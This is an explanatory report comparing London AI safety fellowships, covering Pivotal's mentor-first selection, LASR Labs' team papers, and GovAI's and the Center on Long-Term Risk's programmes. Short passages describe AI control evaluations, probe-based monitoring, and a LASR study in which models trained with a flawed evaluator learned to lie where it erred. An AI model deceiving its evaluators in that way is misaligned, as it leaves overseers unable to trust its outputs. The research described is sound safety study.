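Applicants to Pivotal's 2024 round submitted a preliminary research proposal and had to show that they were promising researchers with a reasonable idea. A research manager then helped each successful applicant improve the proposal and looked for a suitable mentor. This required staff who knew each subject well enough to judge proposals and know who could mentor each fellow. Tilman Räuker's forum page has an advertisement from early 2024 for research managers in biosecurity, AI governance and technical AI safety.

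Pivotal reversed this order for the round that began on 30 June 2025 and now recruits mentors before it invites applications, an approach it calls "mentor-first" (Pivotal Research, 2025). Mentors describe the research they want to supervise, and applicants apply to one or more mentors.

In the early 2026 round, for example, applicants could apply to Tyler Tracy of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, to run "control" evaluations, which test whether a developer's safeguards would still hold if the AI model tried to get round them. Applicants could also apply to Max Reddel to study what middle-sized powers should do about advanced AI, or to Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University to test AI systems' behaviour from a legal point of view. Another mentor, Oscar Delaney, is presumably the person who studied DNA orders as a Cambridge fellow in 2022.

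Pivotal argues that the change makes projects well scoped from the start, because experienced researchers have already thought about which contributions would be most valuable. This seems right for a nine-week programme, where a fellow who spends her first two weeks rewriting a proposal and waiting for a mentor has used up more than a fifth of her time. The new order also removes the risk that Pivotal will accept a fellow and then fail to find her a mentor.

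The change also affects who gets in. A mentor can set a task close to the actual project, which is probably a better test than a general essay. Pivotal says it has found that a strong match with a specific mentor can often matter more than overall background. But a mentor with one place to fill may well prefer the person who can do the project fastest over the one who would learn the most from it. An applicant's chances also depend on how many others choose the same mentor, which she cannot know when she applies.

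A fellow who joins a project that someone else has largely defined also gets less practice in finding a question of her own, and may leave without having done it. ERA considers this an essential part of becoming a researcher. But she sees how an experienced researcher frames a problem, which many beginners need to see before they can do it well. Applicants in 2025 could still take the old route and ask Pivotal to match them with a mentor, though Pivotal strongly recommended that they apply to ERA as well.

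### What Pivotal offered in 2026

Pivotal changed its research subjects along with its selection method. By summer 2025, it had added technical AI governance and narrowed its biosecurity stream to topics where AI and biology overlap, such as testing whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen.

| Round | Dates | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 1 July to 30 August 2024 | Technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity |
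| Fifth | 3 February to 4 April 2025 | Technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity |
| Sixth | 30 June to 29 August 2025 | Technical AI safety, AI governance, technical AI governance, AI and biology |
| Seventh | 9 February to 10 April 2026 | As in the sixth |
| Eighth | 29 June to 28 August 2026 | As in the sixth |
| Biodefence, first round | 3 August to 2 October 2026 | Defence against biological threats |

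In the summer of 2026, the AI safety fellowship ran full-time for nine weeks at LISA, with a group of about 25. Pivotal Research (2026) promised each fellow a weekly meeting with her mentor and another with a research manager. Since mentors now define most projects, research managers no longer have to find a supervisor for every fellow.

Fellows usually produce a paper or policy brief, often of 10 to 20 pages, and they keep ownership of their research. In *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026) list a stipend of £6,000 for a Fellow and £8,000 for a Senior Fellow, with £2,000 towards housing. In 2024 the stipend was £5,000. Pivotal also pays for travel and weekday meals, and in the early 2026 round it offered at least £2,500 for computing.

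Applicants begin with a written form. In April 2026 Pivotal estimated that the main part would take most people under an hour, and each mentor-specific section another 15 to 30 minutes. Shortlisted applicants then do a short video interview, a work task for their chosen mentor, and a personal interview. This order is sensible because the most time-consuming stages come after Pivotal has turned most people down.

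Pivotal says it usually accepts around 3% of applicants. At that rate, a group of 25 would come from more than 800 applicants. Pivotal still pays people to recommend candidates, and it raised the reward for a successful recommendation from $100 in 2025 to $1,000 in 2026. It is presumably trying to reach unusually good candidates who would not have applied on their own.

Pivotal's intended applicants have also changed. In 2024 it especially wanted people with little experience and a deep interest in the subject. Anyone over 18 may still apply, but recent fellows have included a physicist with a doctorate, a software engineer with 20 years' experience and an 18-year-old computer science student. The higher stipend for Senior Fellows probably helps attract older applicants, who have more to give up.

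### The biodefence fellowship

Biosecurity returned in August 2026 as a separate programme, the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship. Pivotal Research (2026) distinguishes biodefence from the wider field of biosecurity, which often emphasises prevention, for example by making laboratories safer or controlling access to pathogens. Biodefence is mainly about protecting people when prevention fails, for example with early detection of outbreaks, good protective equipment, and treatments and plans that are ready to use.

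The format was nearly the same as for the AI fellowship, with nine weeks at LISA, a mentor, a research manager and a group of at least 20. The two programmes overlapped for most of August, so Pivotal may have had 45 or more fellows in London at once. The mentors came from organisations including Coefficient Giving and two groups that work on protection against pandemics, Blueprint Biosecurity and SecureBio. One subject was "mirror life", hypothetical organisms that are built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells and that immune systems might fail to recognise.

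Pivotal ran the biodefence fellowship differently from the AI fellowship. It often encouraged group projects, and it wanted people who could organise and build things as well as researchers, because much of the work in biodefence is not research. Applicants did not need a background in biology. Extensions lasted at most two months, compared with six for the AI fellowship.

Pivotal gave two main reasons for starting the programme. It expects advances in AI to increase biological risks during a transitional period that may begin soon, and it thinks so few people work on defences that even a single cohort would matter a lot. The second reason is plausible for a small field, but it depends on whether organisations can afford to hire the fellows afterwards.

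### Extensions, and a longer round in 2027

A fellow with a strong project can ask Pivotal for up to six more months of funding, mentoring and desk space. Pivotal calls this extension a substantial part of what the fellowship offers. Six months is nearly three times as long as the programme, and gives a fellow time to repeat an experiment that went wrong or revise a paper after criticism.

Pivotal has advertised the extensions with two figures, 70% and 90%, and has not always made clear what they are percentages of. For the early 2026 round, it told EA Forum readers that about 70% of its recent fellows had gone on to funded extensions. In a notice for the same round, Harvard FAS Career Services (2025) described the 70% as the success rate among fellows in the latest cohort who had applied for an extension.

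Extending 70% of applicants can be very different from extending 70% of the whole cohort, unless almost everyone applies. Suppose that 20 fellows finish a round and 12 of them apply for an extension. If Pivotal accepts 70% of the applicants, about eight people stay on, whereas 70% of the whole cohort would be 14.

The 90% is a share of the fellows who applied for extensions. In April 2026 Pivotal wrote that extensions in its last cohort had "an acceptance of ~90%", presumably meaning the cohort that had finished ten days earlier. Ogar (2026), reposting Pivotal's call for applicants that month, wrote that 70–90% of fellows who applied for extensions in the last cohorts received them. Both figures are therefore most likely success rates for extension applications, about 70% for the summer 2025 cohort and about 90% for the next one. If so, the forum announcement overstated how many fellows stayed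 on, unless nearly all of them had applied.

A success rate of 90% is encouraging for a fellow who wants to continue, but it doesn't mean that nine out of ten projects were strong. Fellows whose projects went badly, or who already had a job waiting, may not have applied. Calculating the share of a cohort that continues would also require the number of applications.

Pivotal's next round seems to be longer for all fellows. It begins in London on 18 January 2027, the same day as ERA's, and Pivotal is advertising at least 15 weeks of funded, full-time research. If all fellows get the full 15 weeks, the standard fellowship will include six weeks that fellows in earlier rounds had to apply for. This would make sense if Pivotal was going to approve nearly all the requests anyway, because fellows could plan a larger project from the first day, knowing they had time to finish it. But applicants with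 jobs would have to be away for about three and a half months instead of two.

### Is it worth applying?

A 3% acceptance rate discourages people from applying, and Pivotal worries that they include some of the applicants it most wants. Before its early 2026 round, it published a simple calculator to help people work out whether applying is worth their time. The calculator treats an application as a bet, where the stake is the time spent on the form and the prize is how much more a place is worth to the applicant than what they would otherwise do.

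In symbols, the expected value of applying is

*p* × (*F* + *I* − *C*) + *V* − *hw*

where *p* is the chance of getting a place, *F* is the financial value of the fellowship, *I* is the value of everything else it offers, and *C* is the income she would have earned instead. *V* is what she learns from applying, which Pivotal sets at £10. The cost of applying is *h* hours multiplied by *w*, the value she puts on an hour. If the total is positive, she should apply.

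Pivotal estimated that an average applicant had a 3.5% chance of getting a place. If she spends three hours on the form and values her time at £20 an hour, applying takes £60 worth of her time. Dividing £60 by 0.035 gives about £1,700, so applying is worthwhile if she values a place at more than £1,700 above her alternative. If she also values what she learns from applying at £10, the threshold falls to about £1,430.

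Pivotal worked through two fictional cases. An undergraduate thinks she has a 2% chance, would otherwise earn £3,000 from part-time work, and puts the intangible value of the fellowship at £8,000. An early-career professional thinks he has a 10% chance, would give up £16,000 in pay, and puts the intangible value at £10,000.

| Applicant | Chance | Net value of a place | Cost of applying | Expected value |
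|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate, 4 hours at £20 | 2% | £12,500 | £80 | +£180 |
| Professional as Fellow, 3 hours at £60 | 10% | £1,500 | £180 | −£20 |
| Professional as Senior Fellow, 3 hours at £60 | 10% | £3,500 | £180 | +£180 |
| Professional as Fellow, 2 hours at £60 | 10% | £1,500 | £120 | +£40 |

The undergraduate should apply even though her chances are much worse, because she would give up little by taking a place. Whether the professional should apply depends on the grade of fellowship and on a single hour spent filling in the form. Pivotal shortened its application for the following round for this reason. If the form takes an hour and a half and the chance of a place is 3%, someone who values her time at £20 an hour should apply if a place is worth at least £1,000 more to her than her alternative.

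The longer 2027 round could change the professional's answer again. If his £16,000 was nine weeks' pay, he would give up nearly £27,000 over 15 weeks, so whether he should apply would depend on how much more Pivotal paid him.

Most of the uncertainty is in *I*, the intangible value, which covers contacts, a possible change of career, and the good the applicant might do. Pivotal thinks this is the largest part of the value for most people, and the hardest to estimate. It suggests that someone who considers AI safety the world's most pressing problem might value her contribution at tens of thousands of "moral pounds". That seems too generous to me. The number of places is fixed, so if she doesn't take one, somebody else will. The good she does by taking it is only the difference between her work and theirs, which may be small.

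At a 3.5% acceptance rate, there are about 29 applications for every place. If each takes three hours and an hour is worth £20, applicants together spend about £1,700 worth of time per place, which is the same as the threshold for the single applicant. Pivotal spends none of this time, and it benefits from having more people to choose from. In line with that interest, it advises readers who get the answer "don't apply" but feel that it is wrong to trust their gut and apply, and those who get "apply" but feel unsure to trust the numbers.

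Pivotal also gave examples of people who should not apply, such as someone with a 1% chance of getting in, a very good job and no firm interest in AI safety. It warned that applicants both overestimate and underestimate their chances. It also acknowledged that a pound matters more to someone who might not be able to pay her rent than to someone who would just save less that year, and the calculator ignores this.

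A commenter who described himself as the demotivated person Pivotal had in mind thought the case against applying was stronger than this. He wrote that many applicants are looking for a new position and already applying to as many as they have the energy for. If they skipped Pivotal's form, they would use the three hours to apply elsewhere, perhaps for a job they had a better chance of getting, rather than to relax.

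He also doubted that the average acceptance rate meant much. If Pivotal wants exceptional people, a minority of applicants may each have a good chance and the rest almost none. If a tenth of applicants had a 30% chance each, the others would each have just over half a percent. Spending three hours on an application, at £20 an hour, would then be worthwhile for them only if a place were worth nearly £11,000 more than their alternative.

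Applications with better odds were also more likely to lead to an interview, from which he would learn more than from a rejection without feedback. They might bring several offers at about the same time, so that he could compare them. They also made a long, demoralising series of rejections less likely.

Pivotal replied that most applicants do not spend all their time and energy on applications, and that those who do can account for this in the hourly value they enter in the calculator. Applicants can also adjust that value for how unpleasant they find applying. Someone who earns £50 an hour but enjoys filling in forms at the weekend might value her time at £5 an hour, and someone unemployed who hates it might value hers at £200. Pivotal thought it much more important for applicants to be right about what they would do during the fellowship, which takes more than a hundred times as many hours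 as the application.

The arithmetic in Pivotal's reply is right, but Pivotal seems not to have noticed how much it was conceding. If the other application also takes three hours and offers a 10% chance of something worth £2,000 more than the applicant's present situation, she gives up an expected £200 by choosing Pivotal's form instead. A place at Pivotal must then be worth about £5,700 to her, rather than £1,700, to justify applying. It may well be worth that much, but she would get the wrong answer if she used an ordinary hourly wage in the calculation. The commenter remained unsure and thought he might apply anyway.

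He also had the impression that these fellowships were becoming more competitive every year. Pivotal's rough guess was that acceptance rates in AI safety programmes had stayed about the same for two years, because the number of places had grown with the number of applicants. Its own places had increased from 15 in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Much of this growth came from running twice instead of once, since the average round grew only from 15 places to 19. Pivotal thought that the best applicants had probably become more exceptional, but that the last place was about as hard to get as before. A steady acceptance rate is weak evidence for the latter, because the difficulty also depends on how good the additional applicants are.

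## LASR Labs: team research towards a technical paper

LASR Labs admits fellows before they choose a project. They spend a week comparing several projects, and LASR then puts them in teams, each with twelve weeks to write a paper on one of the projects. At ERA, by contrast, fellows devise their own questions, and at Pivotal they usually apply to a mentor who already has one. LASR's team format comes from a student group in Oxford, whose organisers wanted several students to learn from one hour of an expert's time.

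### From Oxford to London

The Oxford group started as part of an AI society rather than an effective altruism group. Its organisers found that this reached a much larger technical audience. Between 24 and 73 people came to each of its first nine talks, and 65 signed up for its introductory course. It also ran "Labs", in which students did a research project with about an hour of expert supervision a week. The organisers thought this would be particularly useful if the field was short of mentors. They later changed their minds about much of what they had written about the group, but the Labs continued.

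Open Philanthropy supported AI Safety Hub, the organisation that grew out of the group, in September 2022, and then gave it a further £37,359 to match students with mentors for the Labs. But AI Safety Hub could not afford to pay the participants in its summer 2023 round. Five groups of three to five people worked for 12 weeks, some of them part-time, and each group aimed to write a paper in the style of a machine learning conference.

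One group trained language models with feedback from an evaluator that made systematic mistakes. The models learned to lie, and larger models learned to lie specifically in the cases the evaluator got wrong. Another group compared 17 ways of specifying a task for a learning agent and worked out which could express tasks that the others could not. AI Safety Hub had mainly wanted to get people started in safety research and was pleasantly surprised by the quality of the papers.

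In 2024 the programme became London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs and moved into the LISA office. It first advertised 12 full-time weeks in teams of four, and later that year 13 weeks in teams of three or four. It offered participants £11,000 for the round that began in early 2025 (Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs*). LASR Labs is now a project of Arcadia Impact, which helps people into careers on global problems. Felix Hofstätter, a member of the 2023 group that studied lying, seems to have returned recently as a supervisor.

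LASR Labs appears to be unrelated to the British government's Laboratory for AI Security Research, which is also called LASR. Horton (2024), in *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security*, reports that the government laboratory began in November 2024 with more than £8 million of public money. Its partners include the Alan Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast and the University of Oxford, and its stated purpose is to strengthen national security and defence while supporting British commerce. LASR Labs was using its name several months before the government laboratory began.

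### Learning to choose a question

In week 0, the first of thirteen weeks, participants compare projects that each address a specific way AI could cause a catastrophe. They ask what they would learn from each project and how that could reduce the risk.

Recent topics include mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Some teams build "model organisms", models trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it. A participant might have to compare a project on why a flaw appears during training with one on whether a test would catch it. Both could produce a good paper, but one might be much more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

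LASR Labs argues that learning to judge which projects are promising often takes many years, and that hiring managers at safety organisations regard this "research taste" as one of the most important skills. It now emphasises research taste more than it used to. The calls for the 2025 and 2026 rounds described week 0 in much the same way, but in the call for January 2027 LASR Labs adds that choosing the question is often the decision with the most leverage, and that the programme may particularly suit people who want to improve their taste.

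The growth of AI assistance may be part of the reason. LASR Labs added guidance on automating research to its summer 2026 programme. If software can write much of the code and run many of the experiments, a team can finish a poor project faster than before, so recognising poor projects matters more.

However, a single week can't teach much of a skill that takes years to learn. Participants practise comparing other people's proposals, which is easier than thinking of one. Feedback is also slow, because a team knows by week 13 whether its project produced a paper but may not learn for another year or two whether anyone needed the answer. Participants may also favour a project as much for its well-known supervisor as for its question. Still, Week 0 lets them hear and argue about the case for several projects before they commit, a chance Pivotal's applicants don't get.

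### What a team changes

The remaining twelve weeks end with a submission to a conference or workshop, or at least a preprint, which is a paper posted online before peer review. During this time, LASR Labs runs workshops on writing and engineering, invites speakers, and offers career coaching and help with productivity. But much of the pressure to keep going comes from the team, because in a group of four the others may need someone's results that afternoon, while a person working alone can put off a difficult experiment for a week before her mentor finds out.

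The original argument for teams was that they save supervisors' time. At the Oxford group's rate of an hour a week, supervising a twelve-week project takes 12 hours, however many students work on it. Supervising four fellows on separate projects would take 48 hours. Teams therefore let more people start when mentors are scarce, though each person gets less individual attention.

Teams produce fewer papers per participant. Four people working for twelve weeks put 48 person-weeks into one paper, compared with nine for a Pivotal fellow working alone. LASR Labs says the extra labour allows more rigour, which is plausible, because one member can try to break a result while another extends it to a second model. But if the question turns out to be bad, it wastes the summer's work of four people instead of one. The choice in week 0 therefore matters more, and no individual controls it, so a participant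 whose first choice is popular may spend three months on her second.

Participants also share the credit for a paper. The four who wrote "A is for Absorption", a paper from the 2024 round, noted on its first page that they had contributed equally. Later papers follow academic custom and cite it as "Chanin et al.", which names only the first of the four. The paper is still proof that the other three can take part in research, but an employer who wants to know whether one of them could lead a project would have to ask the supervisor.

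### The publication record

Most of LASR Labs' papers have appeared at NeurIPS, a conference that accepts papers at two levels, which makes the programme's results easy to misread. The main conference reviews full papers competitively and rejects most of them. Workshops are smaller meetings on particular subjects, held alongside the main conference, and accept shorter and less finished work. A few main-conference papers also get an "oral", meaning a talk rather than only a poster.

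*LASR Labs* (Riggs, Robertson and LASR Labs, 2025) gives the figures for 2023 and 2024, and a later call from LASR Labs gives the figure for spring 2025.

| Cohort | Accepted | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, as AI Safety Hub Labs | 4 of 5 groups | Three at NeurIPS workshops; the fourth presumably at the main ICLR conference |
| 2024 | 5 of 5 papers | NeurIPS workshops; one later reached the main conference |
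| Spring 2025 | 50% of papers | NeurIPS, apparently the main conference |

For 2023, AI Safety Hub named three workshop papers and had two more under review. LASR Labs later counted four groups with papers at NeurIPS workshops or ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, so one of the two under review must have been accepted.

LASR Labs counts three papers in the main conference at NeurIPS 2025, one of them an oral. NeurIPS lists the oral, "A is for Absorption", in the session *Oral 4A Language Model 2* on 4 December 2025. The call for summer 2026 mentions this paper immediately after the spring 2025 cohort, but the work dates from 2024. It appears twice in the record because Chanin and colleagues had presented an earlier version at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on interpretable AI. If the other two main-conference papers are the successful half of the spring 2025 cohort's papers, that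 cohort wrote four.

One of the two, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), is about monitoring. A LASR Labs team of four, with a supervisor, wanted a low-compute way to flag conversations in which an AI's answer could lead to serious harm. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. They trained the probes on the activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, as it processed artificial conversations, then tested them on real ones.

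The version of *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* presented at ICML 2025 reports a mean score above 0.91 for the probes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models that read the conversation, using roughly a millionth of the computation. A company could therefore run a probe on every conversation and send only the suspicious ones to a monitor that needs more computation.

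This is a strong record for short projects by people who are mostly new to the field. The 2024 result is less impressive than it looks, because all five papers were accepted at workshops and only one is known to have gone further. LASR Labs had run two more rounds by the time it advertised the January 2027 one, but that call lists highlights rather than the share of each cohort's papers that were accepted.

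### "A is for Absorption"

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified a fault in one of the main tools for reading a model's internal features. Its acknowledgements credit the LASR Labs programme.

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers think of many concepts as directions in the space of these lists. An activation for "short" might have a component along a direction for "starts with S" and another along a direction for the word itself. The model has more concepts than the list has numbers, so the directions overlap and individual numbers are hard to interpret.

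A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. It takes an activation *a* and computes

*f* = ReLU(*Ea* + *b*)  and  *â* = *Df* + *c*

where ReLU turns negative values into zero. The entries of *f* are called latents. The encoder *E* determines when each latent is active, or "fires", and the decoder *D* determines which direction it adds to the reconstruction *â*. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make *â* close to *a*, while a penalty keeps most latents at zero. Ideally, each latent then stands for one concept that a person can name.

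Chanin and colleagues asked whether such a latent fires every time it should. They tested this on the first letters of tokens because anyone can check the right answer for every token. For each letter, they trained a probe on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They compared each probe with the best-matching latent in autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released for the model. No autoencoder did as well as the probes.

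Latent 6510 in an autoencoder for layer 3 looked like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which counts both false alarms and misses, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. Latent 1085 fired instead, as it did on "SHORT" and other variants.

Latent 1085's direction pointed only about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly. It therefore supplied about as much of the "starts with S" signal as the main latent normally would. To check that the model used this signal, the team set latent 1085 to zero. The model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they did the same to any other latent. When they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The specific latent had taken over part of the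 general one's function, which the team called "feature absorption".

This happens because the autoencoder is penalised for the total strength at which its latents fire. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and that each latent's output direction also has length 1. If two separate latents represent the token "short", each fires with strength 1, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can reproduce the same activation with strength √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. Because "short" always starts with S, the combined latent is never wrong. The autoencoder therefore does better on its training objective if the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short".

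The team reproduced this in a toy model with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly. The team then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, so that feature 0 was present in 25% of the inputs and feature 1 in 5%. The latent that appeared to detect feature 0 stopped firing whenever both were present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing feature 0.

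Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder divides one concept between several latents. In one case the team found separate latents for capital and lower-case L, and someone who finds both can still recognise the letter. With absorption, the exceptions look arbitrary, and there may be many of them.

To measure how common it was, the team looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but the main latents missed. They counted a token as absorbed if a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling and also pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is

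absorbed tokens ÷ tokens the probe classifies correctly

The team found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained themselves on two other small models. The absorption rate was higher in larger autoencoders and in those that allowed fewer latents to fire at once.

Their measure probably gives too low a rate, because it misses cases where several latents act together or the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter elsewhere. A more basic limitation is that the experiments covered only spelling. Chanin and colleagues worried about using latents to detect deception or bias, since a detector with arbitrary gaps could miss an important case. Their concern applies if deception has more specific forms, just as "short" is a specific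 case of "starts with S". That seems likely, but they did not test it.

Other researchers soon took up the problem. *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up from October 2024, eliminated absorption in artificial examples by making the encoder and decoder use the same directions. A latent that adds "starts with S" to the reconstruction must then also respond to it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposed a design in which the first few latents have to reconstruct the activation without the rest, so general concepts have to work without the specific ones. This design recovered the features in a toy model based on the LASR Labs team's. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that its design generally has lower absorption than a standard one.

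The absorption measure was also still in use in the summer of 2026. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes an improved version that detects partial absorption. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), this version can be used in all layers because it measures each latent's contribution to the probe directly. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) used an absorption score to study autoencoders for models that had been made smaller. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extended the test from letters to families of concepts, and kept the minimum similarity of 0.025 that the LASR Labs team had picked by looking at its data.

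That is unusual influence for a summer project, but the team had some advantages. David Chanin and Joseph Bloom, who was presumably the supervisor, helped write SAELens, the software used to train the toy autoencoders. Bloom had also helped build the website where the team looked up what individual latents respond to. LASR Labs' format seems to have been enough to find the problem and show that it was real, but the paper was not finished in twelve weeks. The October follow-up acknowledged that the original explanation for absorption was only a guess, so the toy model and the proof in the final paper came later. The authors presented it at the main conference more than a year after they had posted the first version.

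### The January 2027 round

Applications for the next round closed on 20 September 2026. Each participant will receive £15,000 for the thirteen weeks, along with food, flights and a desk at LISA. The stipend was £11,000 from the round that began in early 2025 through the summer 2026 round, which ends on 16 October. The increase is 36%, from about £850 a week to about £1,150.

LASR Labs wants people with machine learning engineering experience and strong quantitative skills who hope to join a technical safety team within a year. It has no formal entry requirements, and some past participants had never worked on AI safety. It says 90% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. Someone who already has their own research question, or wants to work on policy, would do better to apply to ERA or Pivotal.

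## Fellowships inside research institutes: GovAI and the Center on Long-Term Risk

ERA, Pivotal and LASR Labs mostly train people for jobs at other organisations, and most of their mentors work elsewhere too. For example, Cath Ge-Wang, a mathematics undergraduate at Oxford, did her summer 2026 ERA fellowship project with two researchers at UK AISI, according to ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*. She had already worked with Redwood Research and planned to go on to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

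The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Center on Long-Term Risk are research institutes that also run fellowships. Fellows work alongside staff who study the same subjects, one of whom often supervises them. The institute can later offer a job to a fellow whose work its staff have seen for two or three months. This appeals to beginners, but it also means that the people teaching them have their own research programmes and may be deciding whether to hire them.

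### GovAI's route from Oxford to London

GovAI studies how governments, companies and other institutions should handle advanced AI. It grew out of a research group started at Yale in 2016 and a programme started at Oxford in 2017. In 2018 it became a centre within FHI, the Oxford institute that ran the 2020 remote fellowship.

GovAI left Oxford University around the start of 2022. Its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI company, but Oxford told him he could not hold both jobs. GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his appointment, so it became an independent non-profit. GovAI also expected less administration outside the university, and most of its members already worked at other institutions.

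Dafoe was initially going to stay on as co-leader. A commenter on the announcement saw a severe conflict of interest, because GovAI researches how states might regulate AI companies and one of its leaders would be working for such a company. GovAI replied that people would stay out of decisions where they had a clear conflict, and that no single sector would have a majority on its board. By the time GovAI relaunched, Dafoe had become its president, an advisory role, and Ben Garfinkel was running the organisation, as he still is.

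The new non-profit stayed in the same Oxford building as FHI and ran two fellowship rounds a year for junior researchers. The university later closed FHI, telling the Oxford Times that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue its work. GovAI moved to King's Cross in London in April 2025 and had 40 full-time staff by the end of that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It has its own office, so its fellows don't work at LISA alongside fellows from Pivotal and LASR Labs.

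### The seasonal fellowship

GovAI's three-month Seasonal Fellowship hosted 81 fellows in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, in two London rounds and one in Washington. The director's introduction to the same annual report gives the number as 74. Applications nearly doubled, to 18,000, so about one in 220 led to a place, compared with about one in 33 at Pivotal. This comparison is rough because some people apply to more than one round, and applicants usually apply most of a year before they would finish.

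The next London round runs from 18 January to 9 April 2027. Fellows work full-time in the office for a salary of £12,000 (£1,000 a week). GovAI also helps pay for travel to London, provides lunch on weekdays, and can sponsor a three-month work visa. It sometimes makes other arrangements for senior professionals and academics who could not otherwise come.

Applicants choose one of two tracks. Fellows on the older one, the Research Track, spend two weeks exploring AI governance, then settle on a proposal with their supervisors' advice and spend the remaining ten weeks on the research. They might write a report, journal article, opinion piece or blog post, and research managers help them decide which would be most useful for their question. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* recommends the track to people who expect to produce or rely on research or policy analysis in their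 jobs.

Calvin Duff's project shows how much freedom this allows. He spent a Winter Fellowship, most likely the one in early 2026, studying how people in Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI, according to *2026 AI Policy Fellows* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where he then became a senior fellow. Western writers and officials often guess at how Beijing or the Chinese public will react to American predictions about AI, but few can read the discussion themselves. Duff could because his decade in the British Foreign Office included a posting as vice consul in Hong Kong and two years of training in Cantonese and written Chinese. He had also built neural networks at NASA.

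He was not a beginner, and GovAI seems to want more people like him. It has no formal requirements, but it expects the most promising candidates to have done graduate study, research or professional work in a relevant area. Many undergraduates who would have had a fair chance of getting a place in Cambridge in 2022 would struggle to get one here.

The Applied Track is for work other than traditional research. GovAI introduced it in the summer of 2026 because organisations in the field were short of operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who can deal with policymakers. Fellows have organised a series of events, designed a training programme for policymakers, planned an AI safety organisation's publicity and built software to automate an organisation's internal work. Some have written policy memos, so the two tracks overlap somewhat. GovAI now advises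 people who want to do policy research, or explain research to policymakers, to choose the Research Track.

On the Applied Track, GovAI or a partner organisation proposes the project. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* gives four examples of partners from summer 2026: UK AISI; the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks; FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research; and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group. GovAI has not promised that the same four will take part in 2027. Its more recent list of past partners also includes Coefficient Giving, which funds GovAI.

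*Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, GovAI's first advertisement for the track, offered fellows work on projects of their own choice. Letting partners propose the work instead makes sense for people from other fields. An experienced events manager knows how to run a conference but may not know which conference AI governance needs, while a think tank that has been meaning to organise one for a year does. The partner also gets three months of skilled work and a chance to assess a possible employee. A fellow who hopes for a job there would do well to ask, before agreeing to a project, whether the partner expects to have an opening.

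Fellows on both tracks attend weekly seminars, question-and-answer sessions with experts, and skills workshops. They also present unfinished work to one another. GovAI encourages them to discuss their next jobs with its staff during the fellowship.

### How GovAI selects fellows

Applications for the Research Track closed on 12 July 2026, about two months before ERA's and LASR Labs' deadlines for January. Both tracks have the same three stages. Applicants submit a written application, and those who pass an initial selection take an automated abstract reasoning test of about 20 minutes. In August, GovAI invites some of them to do a paid work test. Interviews and reference checks follow in September, and final decisions in October.

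GovAI has good reason to automate part of this. Spending ten minutes on each of 18,000 applications would take 3,000 hours, well over a year of one person's working time. But GovAI wants Research Track applicants to have clear writing, even-handedness, relevant knowledge and good judgement about which questions to pursue. An abstract reasoning test measures these indirectly at best, and it may be even worse at identifying a good communications manager for the Applied Track. The paid work test is closer to the job, but it only helps the applicants who reach that stage.

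People who missed the winter deadline can apply until 22 November 2026 for either track of the next London round, which runs from 7 June to 27 August 2027.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk (a different organisation from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience) is a much smaller institute. It works on "s-risks", or suffering risks, which are ways the future could contain suffering on an enormous scale. Unlike most existential risk research, its work focuses less on extinction than on futures in which powerful AI systems fight one another or try to cause harm for its own sake.

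The Center on Long-Term Risk has run a summer research fellowship every year since 2020. The 2025 round attracted a record number of applications, but the center took only four fellows so that it could supervise them well and keep its hiring standard high. Its *Summer Research Fellowship 2025* announced a focus on experiments with AI models, which the 2026 round shared.

Many of these experiments are about personas, the characters that language models take on. An AI system indifferent to people might hurt them as a side effect of pursuing something else, but a sadistic or spiteful one would have a reason to make them suffer. The Center therefore wants to know what kind of training produces such traits. In one unpublished project, its researchers trained models on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, to see whether the models became spiteful in other situations too.

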